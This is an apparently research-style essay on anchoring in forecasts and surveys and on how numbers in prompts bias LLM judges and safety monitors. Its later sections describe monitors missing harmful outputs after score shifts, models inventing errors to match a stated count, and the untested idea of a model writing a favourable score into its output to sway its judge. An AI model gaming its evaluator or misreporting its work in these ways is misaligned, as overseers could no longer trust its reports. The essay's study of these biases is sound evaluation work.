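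The battery result is weak evidence of anchoring. A pull towards 70% would produce this kind of result, since if every probability moved 5% of the way to 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to 102%. But a note about having had coffee that morning, which contained no number, also increased the incoherence significantly. Andrews and Sarkar also report only the size of the incoherence, not whether the probabilities moved towards 70%. A note about a battery at 30% would be a good test, because a pull towards 30% would make the sums fall below 100%. In any case, the 70% is an incidental number on the same scale as the answer, not a threshold for the share's return.

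OptimismBench includes 96 "dose-response" items, which describe evidence for the same outcome at four levels of strength. The stated probability should rise or fall steadily from one level to the next. In English, five models got the order wrong in 28% to 33% of comparisons. In ten languages, the rates for three models ranged from 26% to 47%. A threshold check keeps the evidence the same and varies the event, so these reversals don't directly show how models respond to thresholds.

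Some of these errors may come from the test rather than the models. The English rates are all close to one third, and each set of four levels has three steps. If one step in each set didn't strengthen the evidence as intended, a perfectly consistent model would be marked wrong on a third of the comparisons.

Another OptimismBench test, closer to a threshold check, checks whether a model rates two things happening together as more likely than one of them alone. This is the same kind of mistake as rating a 75% share of Donbass as more likely than a 70% share. The five models made it in 0% to 10% of cases in English.

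### What coherence checks miss

The forecaster whose probabilities all move towards 50% would pass every check across thresholds. The stated probabilities in the table fall steadily from 73% to 27%, and each would add up to 100% with the probability of the opposite event. A coherent forecaster with a wider spread of beliefs would state the same probabilities. Adding more thresholds would not reveal the difference, as long as the pull towards 50% stayed the same.

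A question about a range might reveal this kind of bias. The table's probabilities imply a 46% chance (73% minus 27%) that the quantity will be within one standard deviation of the centre. If the forecaster gives 68% when asked about that range directly, the answers conflict. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 events include ranges, so their method could detect the bias, but only if the numbers in the range question didn't distort the answer in the same way.

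Very confident forecasters can pass coherence checks without being accurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Matta and colleagues found a milder case when they tested a Qwen model on two-step questions. Given the answer to the first step, the model should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. When they measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer, it broke this rule on 31% of questions. When they asked the model to state its confidence, the figure fell to 4.9%, mainly because its stated confidence was almost always near certainty.

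Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal that sort of overconfidence, but it can't show whether a forecaster who seems underconfident has beliefs that are too vague or started with sound beliefs that the thresholds distorted. To find out, an experimenter also needs forecasts of the quantity itself, from runs with no threshold in the prompt.

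## Choosing a question format: thresholds, percentiles and open questions

An experimenter can elicit a forecast without stating a threshold by asking for the quantity itself, or by giving a probability and asking for the matching value. Suppose someone's belief about the length of the Elbe follows a normal curve centred on 400 km with a standard deviation of 150 km. The table shows three ways to ask this person about the river's length, and their unbiased answer to each.

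| Format | Question | Unbiased answer | Likely starting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | How likely is the Elbe to be longer than 592 km? | 10% | 592 km, or even odds |
| Percentile | What length does the Elbe have a 10% chance of exceeding? | 592 km | The person's best guess, 400 km |
| Open | How long is the Elbe? | 400 km | Whatever comes to mind, such as another river |

The threshold and percentile questions are about the same point on the same curve, but their starting points can cause opposite errors. If the person answers the percentile question by starting at 400 km and going only half as far as they should, they say 496 km. By their own beliefs, the river has a 26% chance of being longer than that. If seeing 592 km in the threshold question moves their best guess 36% of the way towards that figure, they say 21% instead of 10%. Percentile answers would then make people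 look too sure, and threshold answers would make them look too unsure. The answer to the open question doesn't show how sure the person is.

### The same values seen from both sides

Tversky and Kahneman compared the two formats in their 1974 paper, using 24 quantities such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave the 10th or 90th percentile of their beliefs about each quantity. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each answer was above the true value. If both groups held similar beliefs and neither format biased them, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median odds were 3 to 1.

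| Format | Stated probability of the less likely outcome | How often it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentile | 10% | 24% |
| Threshold | 34% on average | 26% |

Tversky and Kahneman concluded that the group giving percentiles was too extreme and the group judging odds was too conservative. In their view, people who give percentiles start from their best estimate and adjust too little, while people who judge odds start from the stated value or from even odds. Either of the last two starting points would explain why the odds group was too conservative, and the experiment can't show which one people used.

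The evidence that the second group was too conservative is weak. With 24 quantities, a rate of 26% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which is more than the difference between 34% and 26%. The average may also exaggerate how cautious a typical person was. If the spread of best guesses across people were twice as wide as each person's own uncertainty, the average probability would be about 28% even if the median were 10%. The median odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 25%, very close to the 26% of events that happened.

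The percentile group could therefore be responsible for the whole gap. If they adjusted too little, their "10%" values had about a 25% chance of being passed, and the second group estimated that chance correctly. But the gap would also appear if the stated values pulled the second group's answers 47% of the way towards them, since that would turn odds of 9 to 1 against (10%) into 3 to 1 against (25%). To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what the second group believed before they saw any values.

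### Later tests of the two methods

Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, tested the idea that people give narrow ranges because they start from a best guess. They asked for ranges, instead of yes/no answers or probabilities, for unfamiliar quantities such as the area of Singapore. If an unspoken best guess makes ranges too narrow, writing it down first shouldn't improve them and might make them worse.

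People's ranges contained the true value more often when they first wrote down a best guess. When people gave only a range, meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, 34.5% of their ranges contained it. The share was 43.8% for people who wrote down a guess first, but only 35.0% for those told to keep the guess in their heads. Block and Harper suggest that people who have to commit to a figure realise how little they know. On a ten-point scale, people rated their ability to estimate the quantities at 3.5 after writing a guess, compared with 4.3 without one.

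In earlier experiments in the same series, people gave ranges meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value, and about 35% of the ranges did. The participants and some of the quantities differed, but people seem to have treated "90%" much like "50%". This is a serious problem for percentile questions, which rely on people knowing what a given probability feels like.

A direct comparison slightly favours thresholds. In the experiment in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (2008), people either compared fixed values of a quantity (thresholds) with different probabilities, or compared a fixed probability, shown on a wheel, with different values. Thresholds gave slightly more accurate and precise results, with fewer answers in an impossible order. They were also slightly quicker, and most participants preferred them. Percentile questions may still separate good forecasters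 from bad ones more reliably. But the risk of anchoring isn't enough reason to reject thresholds, since a format with less anchoring may have larger errors of other kinds.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Question format can change a headline forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half of the respondents gave the probability of reaching a milestone within fixed numbers of years. The others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

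The combined forecast reached 50% after 34 years when respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, but after 17 when they gave years for fixed probabilities. The published forecast, a 50% chance by 2047, combines answers from both formats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) has newer forecasts, but the 2023 survey is still useful for studying formats because it assigned them at random.

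The 17- and 34-year figures depend on curves fitted to each person's answers, but the raw answers show the same gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers. Respondents given fixed probabilities put a 10% chance at 5 years, a 50% chance at 20 years and a 90% chance at 50 years. The table below uses straight lines between these points to compare them with the probabilities that the other half stated.

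| Years after the survey | Probability implied by fixed-probability answers | Median probability stated for fixed years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 23% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 77% | 50% |

The stated probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years are all lower, which differs from the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found. If each date pulled people's expectations towards itself, the probabilities would move towards 50%. The figure for 10 years would rise above 23%, the figure for 20 years would stay at 50%, and only the figure for 40 years would fall.

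Respondents gave probabilities for all three dates, so the latest date might have shifted their whole timeline later. A 36% pull from 20 years towards 40 would move the median to about 27 years, but the fixed-year answers imply a median of 40. To explain the full gap, the latest date would have to pull the median all the way to 40, with no opposing pull from the 10-year date. Thresholds alone therefore probably explain less than half of the gap.

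Yes-saying would work in the wrong direction, because agreeing that the milestone will arrive by a given year makes the forecast earlier. Adjusting too little from a best guess doesn't fit either, because it would bring the 10% and 90% dates closer to the 50% date without moving the 50% date.

The assumption built into the question is a better candidate explanation. Asking when the chance will reach 90% suggests that it will reach 90%. Respondents who doubted this had to write an enormous number, and a few did. The mean answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years. Respondents asked about the next ten years can easily say that nothing much will happen.

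AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that, while the group was preparing its 2016 survey, people doing paid online tasks also gave later forecasts when asked about fixed years, so the difference isn't limited to AI experts. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more reliable.

Changing the description of the milestone had an even larger effect than changing the format. Some respondents were asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. With fixed probabilities, their median for a 50% chance was 70 years, compared with 20 years for respondents asked about every task. The two milestones sound nearly the same, but respondents asked about occupations had to begin by thinking of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

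A survey could measure the effect of the dates directly by asking some respondents about 5, 10 and 20 years and others about 20, 40 and 80, so that both groups state a probability for 20 years. If the second group's figure were lower, the other dates must have affected it.

### The luck of the draw

The thresholds in a survey affect the result even when nobody is biased. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows this with simulated answers, based on a survey in which people chose what they would pay from a card listing amounts. The simulation assigned each person a random price and recorded the "yes" or "no" consistent with the amount they had chosen. It did this 200 times, drawing new prices each time.

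The estimated values varied surprisingly widely across the 200 samples, although the people and their opinions were the same in each. The simulated answers contained no anchoring or yes-saying, so the variation came only from which price each person happened to get. The paper concludes that researchers may not need elaborate explanations when yes/no questions and other formats give different values.

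A yes/no question gives a less precise estimate of people's average guess than an open question, especially when the threshold is far from that average. Suppose guesses of the Elbe's length follow a normal curve with a known standard deviation of 300 km, and we ask 100 people. The standard error of the estimated average is 30 km with an open question, 38 km with a yes/no question whose threshold is at the average, and 83 km if the threshold is two standard deviations above it. Hardly anyone says "yes" to such a high threshold, so a few more or fewer "yes" answers change the estimate a lot, and we would need nearly eight times as many people to match the open question.

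Chance of this kind can't explain some differences between formats, such as the nine-point gap at $2,000 in the AHEAD survey. But it is a good reason to distrust a difference between averages when each average comes from a few hundred yes/no answers.

### Asking the open question first

If respondents write down an estimate before they see a threshold, the experimenter has a record of what they thought beforehand. Block and Harper found that writing an estimate first also made people less overconfident, but they didn't test whether it protects people from a later threshold. Hurd's homeowners, who had stated their home's value before hearing any threshold, were hardly affected by the starting point, but they also knew the value best.

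The order matters because seeing another person's number can do harm. Block and Harper gave some people a best guess written by someone else. The people who saw it moved their own ranges towards it and rated their ability at 5.1, higher than people who saw no guess rated theirs, but their estimates were not significantly more accurate.

A model may also benefit from committing to an estimate first. In a pilot test by Jhang, GPT-4o-mini estimated probabilities from short stories that gave a starting probability and some evidence. Its average error was 10.9 percentage points when it gave one answer and 19.3 when it gave five estimates in any order. The error fell to 7.3 when the model first committed to one estimate and then gave five in ascending order. The test used only four problems per condition, and none involved a threshold.

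### Several thresholds and balanced wording

Random thresholds let an experimenter measure anchoring bias and partly average it out, but they don't make any single answer less biased. Showing one person several thresholds at once spreads the influence over more numbers but doesn't remove it, because the range the experimenter chose can also act as an anchor.

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) gave GPT-4 12 questions that came with another player's prediction, such as the temperature in Ottawa on a Sunday afternoon. The model gave an estimate without first comparing the quantity with the prediction, so the predictions were anchors but not thresholds. Its average temperature estimate was about 61°F when it was given a prediction of 60°F, and about 76°F when it was given 76°F. With both predictions, it answered 68.5°F, close to the 68°F it gave with neither.

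This worked for the eight questions where the two predictions lay on either side of the model's original answer. On the other four, the answers stayed far from the original. Anyone using this remedy therefore has to ask the open question first, so that they can choose predictions on either side of the answer. The prompts also included a fact, such as the previous Sunday's temperature of 68°F, and GPT-4 may simply have gone back to that figure when the predictions disagreed.

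Balanced wording names both directions, as in "longer or shorter than 543 km?". It reduced reported house values in Hurd's experiment, but it still includes the threshold and does not correct for a preference for the word "longer". Averaging a model's answers to the "longer" and "shorter" versions of a yes/no question cancels a constant leaning towards "yes", but not a pull towards the threshold.

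### Reasons against the number, and warnings

If people mainly recall facts that fit a threshold, asking them for facts that don't fit should reduce its influence. In 2000 Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this on car experts, who estimated the value of a used car after hearing a suggested price. Those who first gave reasons why the price might be wrong were less affected by it, but still affected. The experiment measured only their estimates, so it doesn't show whether the same exercise would change a yes/no answer.

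Huang and colleagues tried a similar remedy on two small models. The model first set out its own standard for judging the answer, then reconsidered and answered. The number of threshold questions showing anchoring fell from 23 of 60 to 11 of 58 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 26 of 60 to 20 of 58 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the best result of the remedies they tested. But incidental numbers affected more questions than before, rising from 35% to 50% of questions for Qwen, so the remedy may suit only thresholds.

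Warnings have less effect. When Block and Harper told some people that estimates like these are usually overconfident, the share of 50% ranges that contained the true value rose from 29% to 38% for unfamiliar quantities. This shows that the warning reduced overconfidence, but it is little evidence about anchoring.

Lou and Sun found no reliable improvement overall when they told GPT-4o to ignore the other player's prediction. On one question, where the two predictions were 8 apart, the average answers were 7.9 apart without the instruction and exactly 8 apart with it. On another, where the predictions were 1,700 apart, the instruction cut the gap between the average answers from 575 to 268. When Huang and colleagues asked their models to think carefully, the number of anchored threshold questions stayed the same for Llama and rose by two for Qwen.

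### Step-by-step reasoning and extra information

Lou and Sun also found that reasoning in steps didn't solve the problem. On the question where the predictions were 1,700 apart, asking GPT-4o to reason in steps widened the gap between its answers from 575 to 896. Asking it to reflect on its answer widened the gap to 674. The same two instructions narrowed the gap slightly for GPT-4.

In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, giving Qwen a second turn to improve its answer raised the share of threshold questions on which an incidental number had an effect from 43% to 55%. Background facts about the topic had mixed effects on threshold questions. For Llama, they more than doubled this share, from 29% to 62%. Such facts may help less than hoped because they can introduce more numbers.

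All these models are old, and a remedy that fails on GPT-4o may work on a model that reasons for much longer. A fair test on newer models would need quantities those models don't already know.

### Asking for several estimates

Averaging two guesses from the same person can be more accurate than using one. In the November 2026 study whose anchoring results appear above, Jhang tested whether a similar method reduces bias in language models. Each model gave five estimates in one reply, with a weight for each, and Jhang used the weighted average instead of a single answer.

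The average anchoring index for random thresholds, measured on the later estimate, fell from 0.946 to 0.338 for Qwen3-8B and rose from 0.039 to 0.197 for gpt-oss-120B. These two results are descriptive and had no planned significance test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no significant change.

The difference may arise because giving five estimates forces a model to consider other values. That helps if the model would otherwise copy the threshold, but not if its first estimate would already be accurate. The pilot test supports this explanation, since GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 6.1 to 14.1 percentage points when it had to give five different whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 7.

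Asking for weights can also make estimates worse. In a follow-up, three measures of error in probability judgments rose by 2 to 4 percentage points when the prompt asked for weights. Using those weights instead of a plain average of the same five answers changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. The harm therefore came from how the prompt changed the estimates, and combining them differently would not have repaired it. The method is worth testing on the intended model and kind of question before use.

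### A protocol for one question

Suppose we want to know how likely people think it is that the Elbe is longer than 543 km. If we needed only the share of people whose best guess is above 543 km, the open question would be enough, and about 400 people would give that share to within five percentage points. For a probability, I would combine the formats:

1. Ask 300 people to write down their best guess, with no example or scale.
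2. Ask the same people for a length that the river has a 10% chance of exceeding, and a length that it has a 10% chance of falling short of.
3. Ask them for the probability that it is longer than 543 km. For a random half, ask about "shorter" instead and subtract the answer from 100%.
4. Ask 300 other people only the question in step 3, with the same two wordings.

Say one person guesses 400 km and gives 300 and 500 km in step 2. A normal curve through these values gives a 3% chance that the length is above 543 km. In step 3, the same person puts that chance at 15%. I would record both figures and use their average, 9%. Tversky and Kahneman's results give some support for averaging. Their two groups stated 10% and 34%, and the midpoint of 22% is closer to how often the events happened than either figure. This evidence comes from one experiment with 24 quantities, so the results should show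 any large gap between the two answers as well as the average.

The answers from the people in step 4 show what the threshold question would have produced on its own. If stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 25 points, there is an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points between the groups. Comparing the two wordings within a group gives a rougher check for yes-saying.

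If people in the first group take three minutes each and people in the second take one, the two groups spend 20 hours answering, which costs $240 at $12 an hour. Asking 300 people only the threshold question would cost $60.

A language model needs five prompts, each in a new conversation: the open question, the two percentile questions and the two wordings of the threshold question. Running each prompt 100 times gives 500 replies, which cost $1 in total at 200 tokens per run and $10 per million tokens. If the model reasons for 5,000 tokens each time, the total is about $25.

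## Numbers in the prompts of AI evaluators

Developers use LLM judges to grade answers, review code and flag unsafe outputs, often in quantities too large for people to check. A judge's prompt can contain several numbers in addition to the material under review. A prompt for judging a second attempt may include the score that an earlier judge gave the first. A proofreading prompt may state how many errors to find. Other prompts include a pass mark, the penalty for each kind of mistake, or a confidence level above which the judge should flag an output.

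Some evaluators must give a score and are told which scores will count as a "yes". In one prompt that Betley and colleagues used, a judge rates from 1 to 7 how clearly a model's reasoning shows awareness of being tested. The prompt also includes the words "decision boundary is at 4". This threshold could influence both the rating and the resulting verdict.

### What each number should change

A number in the prompt can influence the judge without biasing it. The table shows what each kind of number should affect if the judge is meant to give an independent opinion.

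| Number in the prompt | Should change the score or probability | Should change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier judge's score | No | No |
| Expected number of errors | No | No |
| How common failures are | Yes | Yes |
| Pass mark, or costs of mistakes | No | Yes |

The last row follows from a short calculation. Suppose a code reviewer thinks a patch (a proposed change to a program) will fail with probability p. Accepting a bad patch costs A and rejecting a good one costs R. The expected cost is pA for accepting and (1 − p)R for rejecting, so the reviewer should reject when

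p > R / (A + R)

If accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one are equally harmful, the cut-off is 50%. If accepting a bad patch is ten times as harmful, the cut-off falls to 1/11, or 9.1%. These harms don't change the probability p, because they have no effect on whether the patch works.

Moving a pass mark can change the pass rate a great deal even when the scores are unbiased. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, 54% of runs pass at a mark of 75%, 32% at 85% and 7% at 95%. A small bias could also matter, because each point just above 85% contains about 2.4% of the runs. A prompt that lowered every score by two points would therefore make roughly another 5% of runs fail at the 85% mark. But the ranking of the systems hardly changes for marks between 75% and 90%.

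### Earlier scores

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight LLM judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. A second added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers picked at random between 0 and 3.99. They kept this score below the pass mark because only rejected texts come back for another review in the workflow they had in mind.

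The table compares the third prompt with the first, using 185,271 valid scores from all three. Cohen's d is the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score | Cohen's d | Change in share accepted, points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
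| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

For every judge except Llama-3.1-8B, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero. The effect on verdicts depends on how many scores are close to 4. Llama-3.2-3B has the largest d, but its acceptance rate fell by only three points.

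If the judge's scores moved only part of the way towards the pass mark, all these verdicts would stay the same, as in the fixed-point model. An earlier score can change them because it differs from the pass mark. If a text deserves 4.2 and the judge moves 27% of the way towards an earlier score of 2.5, the new score is 3.74 and the text fails.

That 27% comes from a follow-up test in which GPT-4.1 scored one summary. Its average was 4.245 without an earlier score. With one, the new score rose by 0.267 for each extra point in the earlier score. The four earlier scores in the test averaged 2.475, so a pull of that strength predicts an average of

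4.245 − 0.267 × (4.245 − 2.475) = 3.77

The observed average was 3.82, so anchoring can explain the whole change for this summary. It can't explain the drop from 5.00 to 4.36 for a piece of creative writing, because an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9. Perhaps GPT-4.1 gave lower scores simply because the text had failed before. Mentioning that the text was a revision lowered the average to 4.80, even with no earlier score.

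The main experiment can't separate these two causes, because every earlier score was a failing score. Testing an earlier score of 5 would help separate them, since anchoring should then raise the new score. Either way, a judge that doesn't know the score is random might sensibly treat it as a hint about the text, but a second review adds little if it mostly repeats the first.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried two remedies on the summary. They warned GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and revision notes, or had it analyse each criterion before scoring. The total change was −0.43 with the ordinary prompt, −0.46 with the warning and −0.63 with the analysis. With the warning, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but its presence still lowered the new score by about as much as before. These results come from one text and one model, so they are weak evidence about warnings in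 general.

The warning did better on real data from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. The earlier judgments were category labels, not numbers, so they weren't anchors as defined here, but they affected verdicts in a similar way. On 219 messages, GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time without a label and 68% with a wrong one. With the warning, it was right 74% of the time in both cases. On another 222 messages that an older classifier had got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% without seeing the classifier's label and 11% when it saw the label.

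Numbers can also enter a prompt with example answers. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that adding a model answer marked "5" changed between 35% and 49% of scores on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The original prompt had no model answer, so the answer's text may have caused the changes rather than the 5. Scores are also sensitive to other changes in the prompt. On the same two datasets, replacing the digits 1 to 5 with letter grades changed 18% to 31% of scores.

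Earlier material can push later scores away from it. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked four models to rate batches of search results for relevance. In most tests, the models rated the same documents lower after highly relevant documents than after irrelevant ones. The researchers call this threshold priming, but their prompts stated no threshold, and the effect is a contrast, the opposite of anchoring.

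### Expected error counts

Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages, each containing three to seven language errors. Some prompts only asked whether the text had errors. Others said it had "exactly" a certain number and told the model to find the errors. The number was correct, two too high or two too low.

The count stated in the prompt was four higher in the high version than in the low version. The counts reported by two GPT and two Claude models rose by 3.3 to 3.7, or 82% to 94% of that difference. This share is the anchoring index, calculated from means instead of medians. The counts from two Gemini models changed by only 0.1 to 0.2, but these models missed two or three errors per passage with every prompt, so they weren't better judges.

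Such high figures probably reflect instruction-following more than anchoring as psychologists understand it. Someone who asks for exactly six errors seems to know that there are six. Yang doesn't claim to separate the two effects. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when it was given no count. When told that there were six, it reported the same error and five unsupported ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks.

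A correct count can be just as misleading for whoever evaluates the judge. Yang scored the counts with a measure called Count-F1. If a passage has N errors and the model reports M, it is

Count-F1 = 2 × min(M, N) / (M + N)

A model that reports six errors when there are four gets a Count-F1 of 0.8. It can score 1 without reading the passage by copying the correct count from the prompt. On 83 of the passages, Yang also asked for corrected text and checked whether the corrections were right. Stating the true count in the prompt raised Count-F1 by 0.22 on average, but raised the correction score, also on a 0-to-1 scale, by only 0.04.

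### Thresholds that models should follow

A judge can also respond too little to a number. If an overseer changes "flag if you are at least 90% sure" to "at least 50% sure", the judge should flag more outputs. Moon (2026) tested a similar instruction on 12 versions of small open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Moon asked the models factual questions and told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold.

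The models' abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points when the threshold was raised from 50% to 90%, though it should have risen. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised abstentions from 20% to 91%, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% with the line in place still made almost no difference. An overseer who changed the threshold and the wording together could easily attribute the wording's effect to the threshold.

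The models may not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon also told them the probability. A prompt might say that a candidate answer had a 70% chance of being correct, which is enough for a threshold of 50% but not for one of 90%. Moon measured how much more willing the models were to give the answer at the lower threshold for probabilities like this, then subtracted the same difference for probabilities where the correct decision was the same at both thresholds. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where a model that followed the rule would score 1 and one that ignored the threshold would score 0.

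The average rose to 0.182 in an abstract version with no question or answer. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with the question present, but their own abstentions barely changed with the threshold. So a model that can compare two stated numbers won't necessarily apply a threshold to its own uncertainty.

These models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and were deciding whether to answer, not judging other models' work. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives a better idea of what stronger models do. Its tasks, which included deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, expressed the same cut-off as a probability, as penalties for the two kinds of error, or as a bet. A cut-off of 33%, for instance, is equivalent to penalizing a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm. Weaker models acted on different cut-offs depending on the format, and often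 required a higher probability before placing a bet. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model in that comparison.

### When the cut-off changes the probability

It seems safest to ask the judge for a probability and let ordinary code apply the cut-off, provided the cut-off hasn't already altered the probability. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether it does, using four AI code reviewers and 720 patches, half of which had failed their tests. Each reviewer gave a probability of failure and a verdict. In one prompt, accepting a bad patch was as harmful as rejecting a good one, and the stated cut-off was 50%. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as harmful, and the stated cut-off was 9.1%.

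The stated probabilities differed by an average of 14 to 17 percentage points between the two prompts, but most of this was ordinary variation between runs. The difference was two to seven points larger than between repeats of the same prompt, and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro this excess could have been zero.

Even so, the verdicts were poor. Rejecting every patch would have given a loss of 1 per pair of patches (one good and one bad), but GPT-5.5's verdicts gave a loss of 3.74. To lose that much, it must have accepted at least 27% of the bad patches, even if it rejected every good one. When code applied the 9.1% cut-off to the probabilities that GPT-5.5 had given under equal costs, the loss fell to 1.08. The code rejected nearly everything at this cut-off, so the lower loss isn't a sign of skill. But it shows that the high-cost prompt led GPT-5.5 to rate some bad patches below 9.1% that it had rated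 higher under equal costs.

A partial pull towards 9.1% can't explain this, since it would leave those probabilities above the cut-off. GPT-5.5 may have decided to accept a patch and then given a low probability to match. Its verdicts and probabilities agreed on 97% of calls. Mistral-medium-3.5, by contrast, gave the printed cut-off as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where a second model had cleared the patch, and never gave that number when the prompt contained a different cut-off. This looks like copying. The model rejected the patch in all 37 cases, as the prompt required when the probability equalled the cut-off.

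The reviewers did respond to a number that should change the probability. When told that 10% of patches fail rather than 50%, they gave probabilities that were 9 to 24 points lower on average. By Bayes' rule, a rating of 50% should have dropped to 10%. The average drops may therefore have been too small, although very high or very low ratings should change less.

### Thresholds with consequences attached

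A threshold may also matter because of what happens on either side of it. In the Donation Bet, the experiment with the giraffe spots, Betley and colleagues attached a good cause to one side of the threshold and a bad cause to the other. They asked each question both ways to keep anchoring out of the result. Let U be the share of estimates above the threshold when "above" helps the good cause, and D the share above it when "below" does. Then

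moral bias = U − D

If the threshold itself pushes an extra 10% of estimates above the line in both versions, U and D both rise by 0.10 and the difference stays the same. The measure was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so 90% of their estimates fell on the good side. It was 0.16 for GPT-5.6, so 58% did.

The design measures anchoring less well. Betley and colleagues also used thresholds at the 20th and 80th percentiles of a model's ordinary estimates, and report strong anchoring in Claude Opus 4.8. For example, when "below" was good, its estimates were usually much higher with the high threshold than with the low one. But a model that shifted its estimates only to favor the good cause would show the same pattern, because it would have to go lower to get below the low threshold. A better test would use the same two thresholds with no donation. Failing that,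 estimates could be compared with those given without any threshold. If a high threshold raises estimates even when "below" is good, favoring the good cause can't explain the increase.

An LLM judge could face a similar choice if its prompt said that a model scoring below 4 would be withdrawn. The Donation Bet involved estimates, so it doesn't show what a judge would do. In an experiment closer to that situation, Betley and colleagues asked coding agents to grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher scores to answers labeled as coming from more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed this bias in Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

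### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose a judge checks 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. It gives each output a suspicion score and flags those above a cut-off. It catches 90 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, which is 495 false alarms. Now suppose the prompt includes a low suspicion score from an earlier check, and this lowers every new score by 0.44 standard deviations, the size of the effect on Claude-4.5-Sonnet. If the scores of both kinds of output follow normal curves with the same spread, the judge now misses about 20 harmful outputs instead of 10.

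| Judge | Harmful outputs missed | False alarms | Share flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | 10 | 495 | 5.9% |
| Scores 0.44 SD lower | 20 | 184 | 2.6% |
| Scores 0.44 SD higher | 4 | 1,130 | 12.3% |
| 5% of verdicts reversed at random | 14 | 940 | 10.3% |

A shift in the scores makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, while random reversals make both more common. An overseer who sees only the share of outputs flagged can't tell an upward shift from random reversals, although the first catches more harmful outputs and the second catches fewer. The overseer can't reliably infer how common harmful outputs are from that share either. If the overseer still assumes that the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a flagged share of 12.3% implies that more than 8% of outputs are harmful, when the true figure is 1%.

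Running the judge several times and taking a majority vote would remove many of the random reversals but not the shift. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), averaging repeated runs likewise made essay scores more stable but no more accurate. Two of the judges agreed equally well with people about which essays were better, but their scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Correcting a judge's scores using 30 to 100 essays that people had scored was enough to remove most of the correctable error.

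An overseer who has cases that people have labelled can also move the cut-off. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (2026) does this for medical images. It takes the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", and uses labelled cases to choose a cut-off other than 50%. In the example above, lowering the cut-off by 0.44 standard deviations would undo the downward shift, but only if the number in the prompt shifts every score equally. If some outputs come with an earlier score and others don't, no single cut-off suits both, and leaving the earlier score out is simpler.

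### Steps that nobody has tested

The example applies an effect found in texts of middling quality to harmful outputs, which may be easier to recognise. If most harmful outputs score far above the cut-off, a shift of 0.44 standard deviations would move few of them below it. The judges that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested are also much weaker than the best current models, and the results for GPT-5.6 Terra suggest that newer judges may handle stated cut-offs better. On the other hand, none of these experiments tested a model that writes a favourable score into its own output to influence the judge.

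The most direct test of threshold anchoring in a judge is also missing. It would follow the same steps as the Elbe test, with the pass mark as the threshold and the judge's scores as the open answers.

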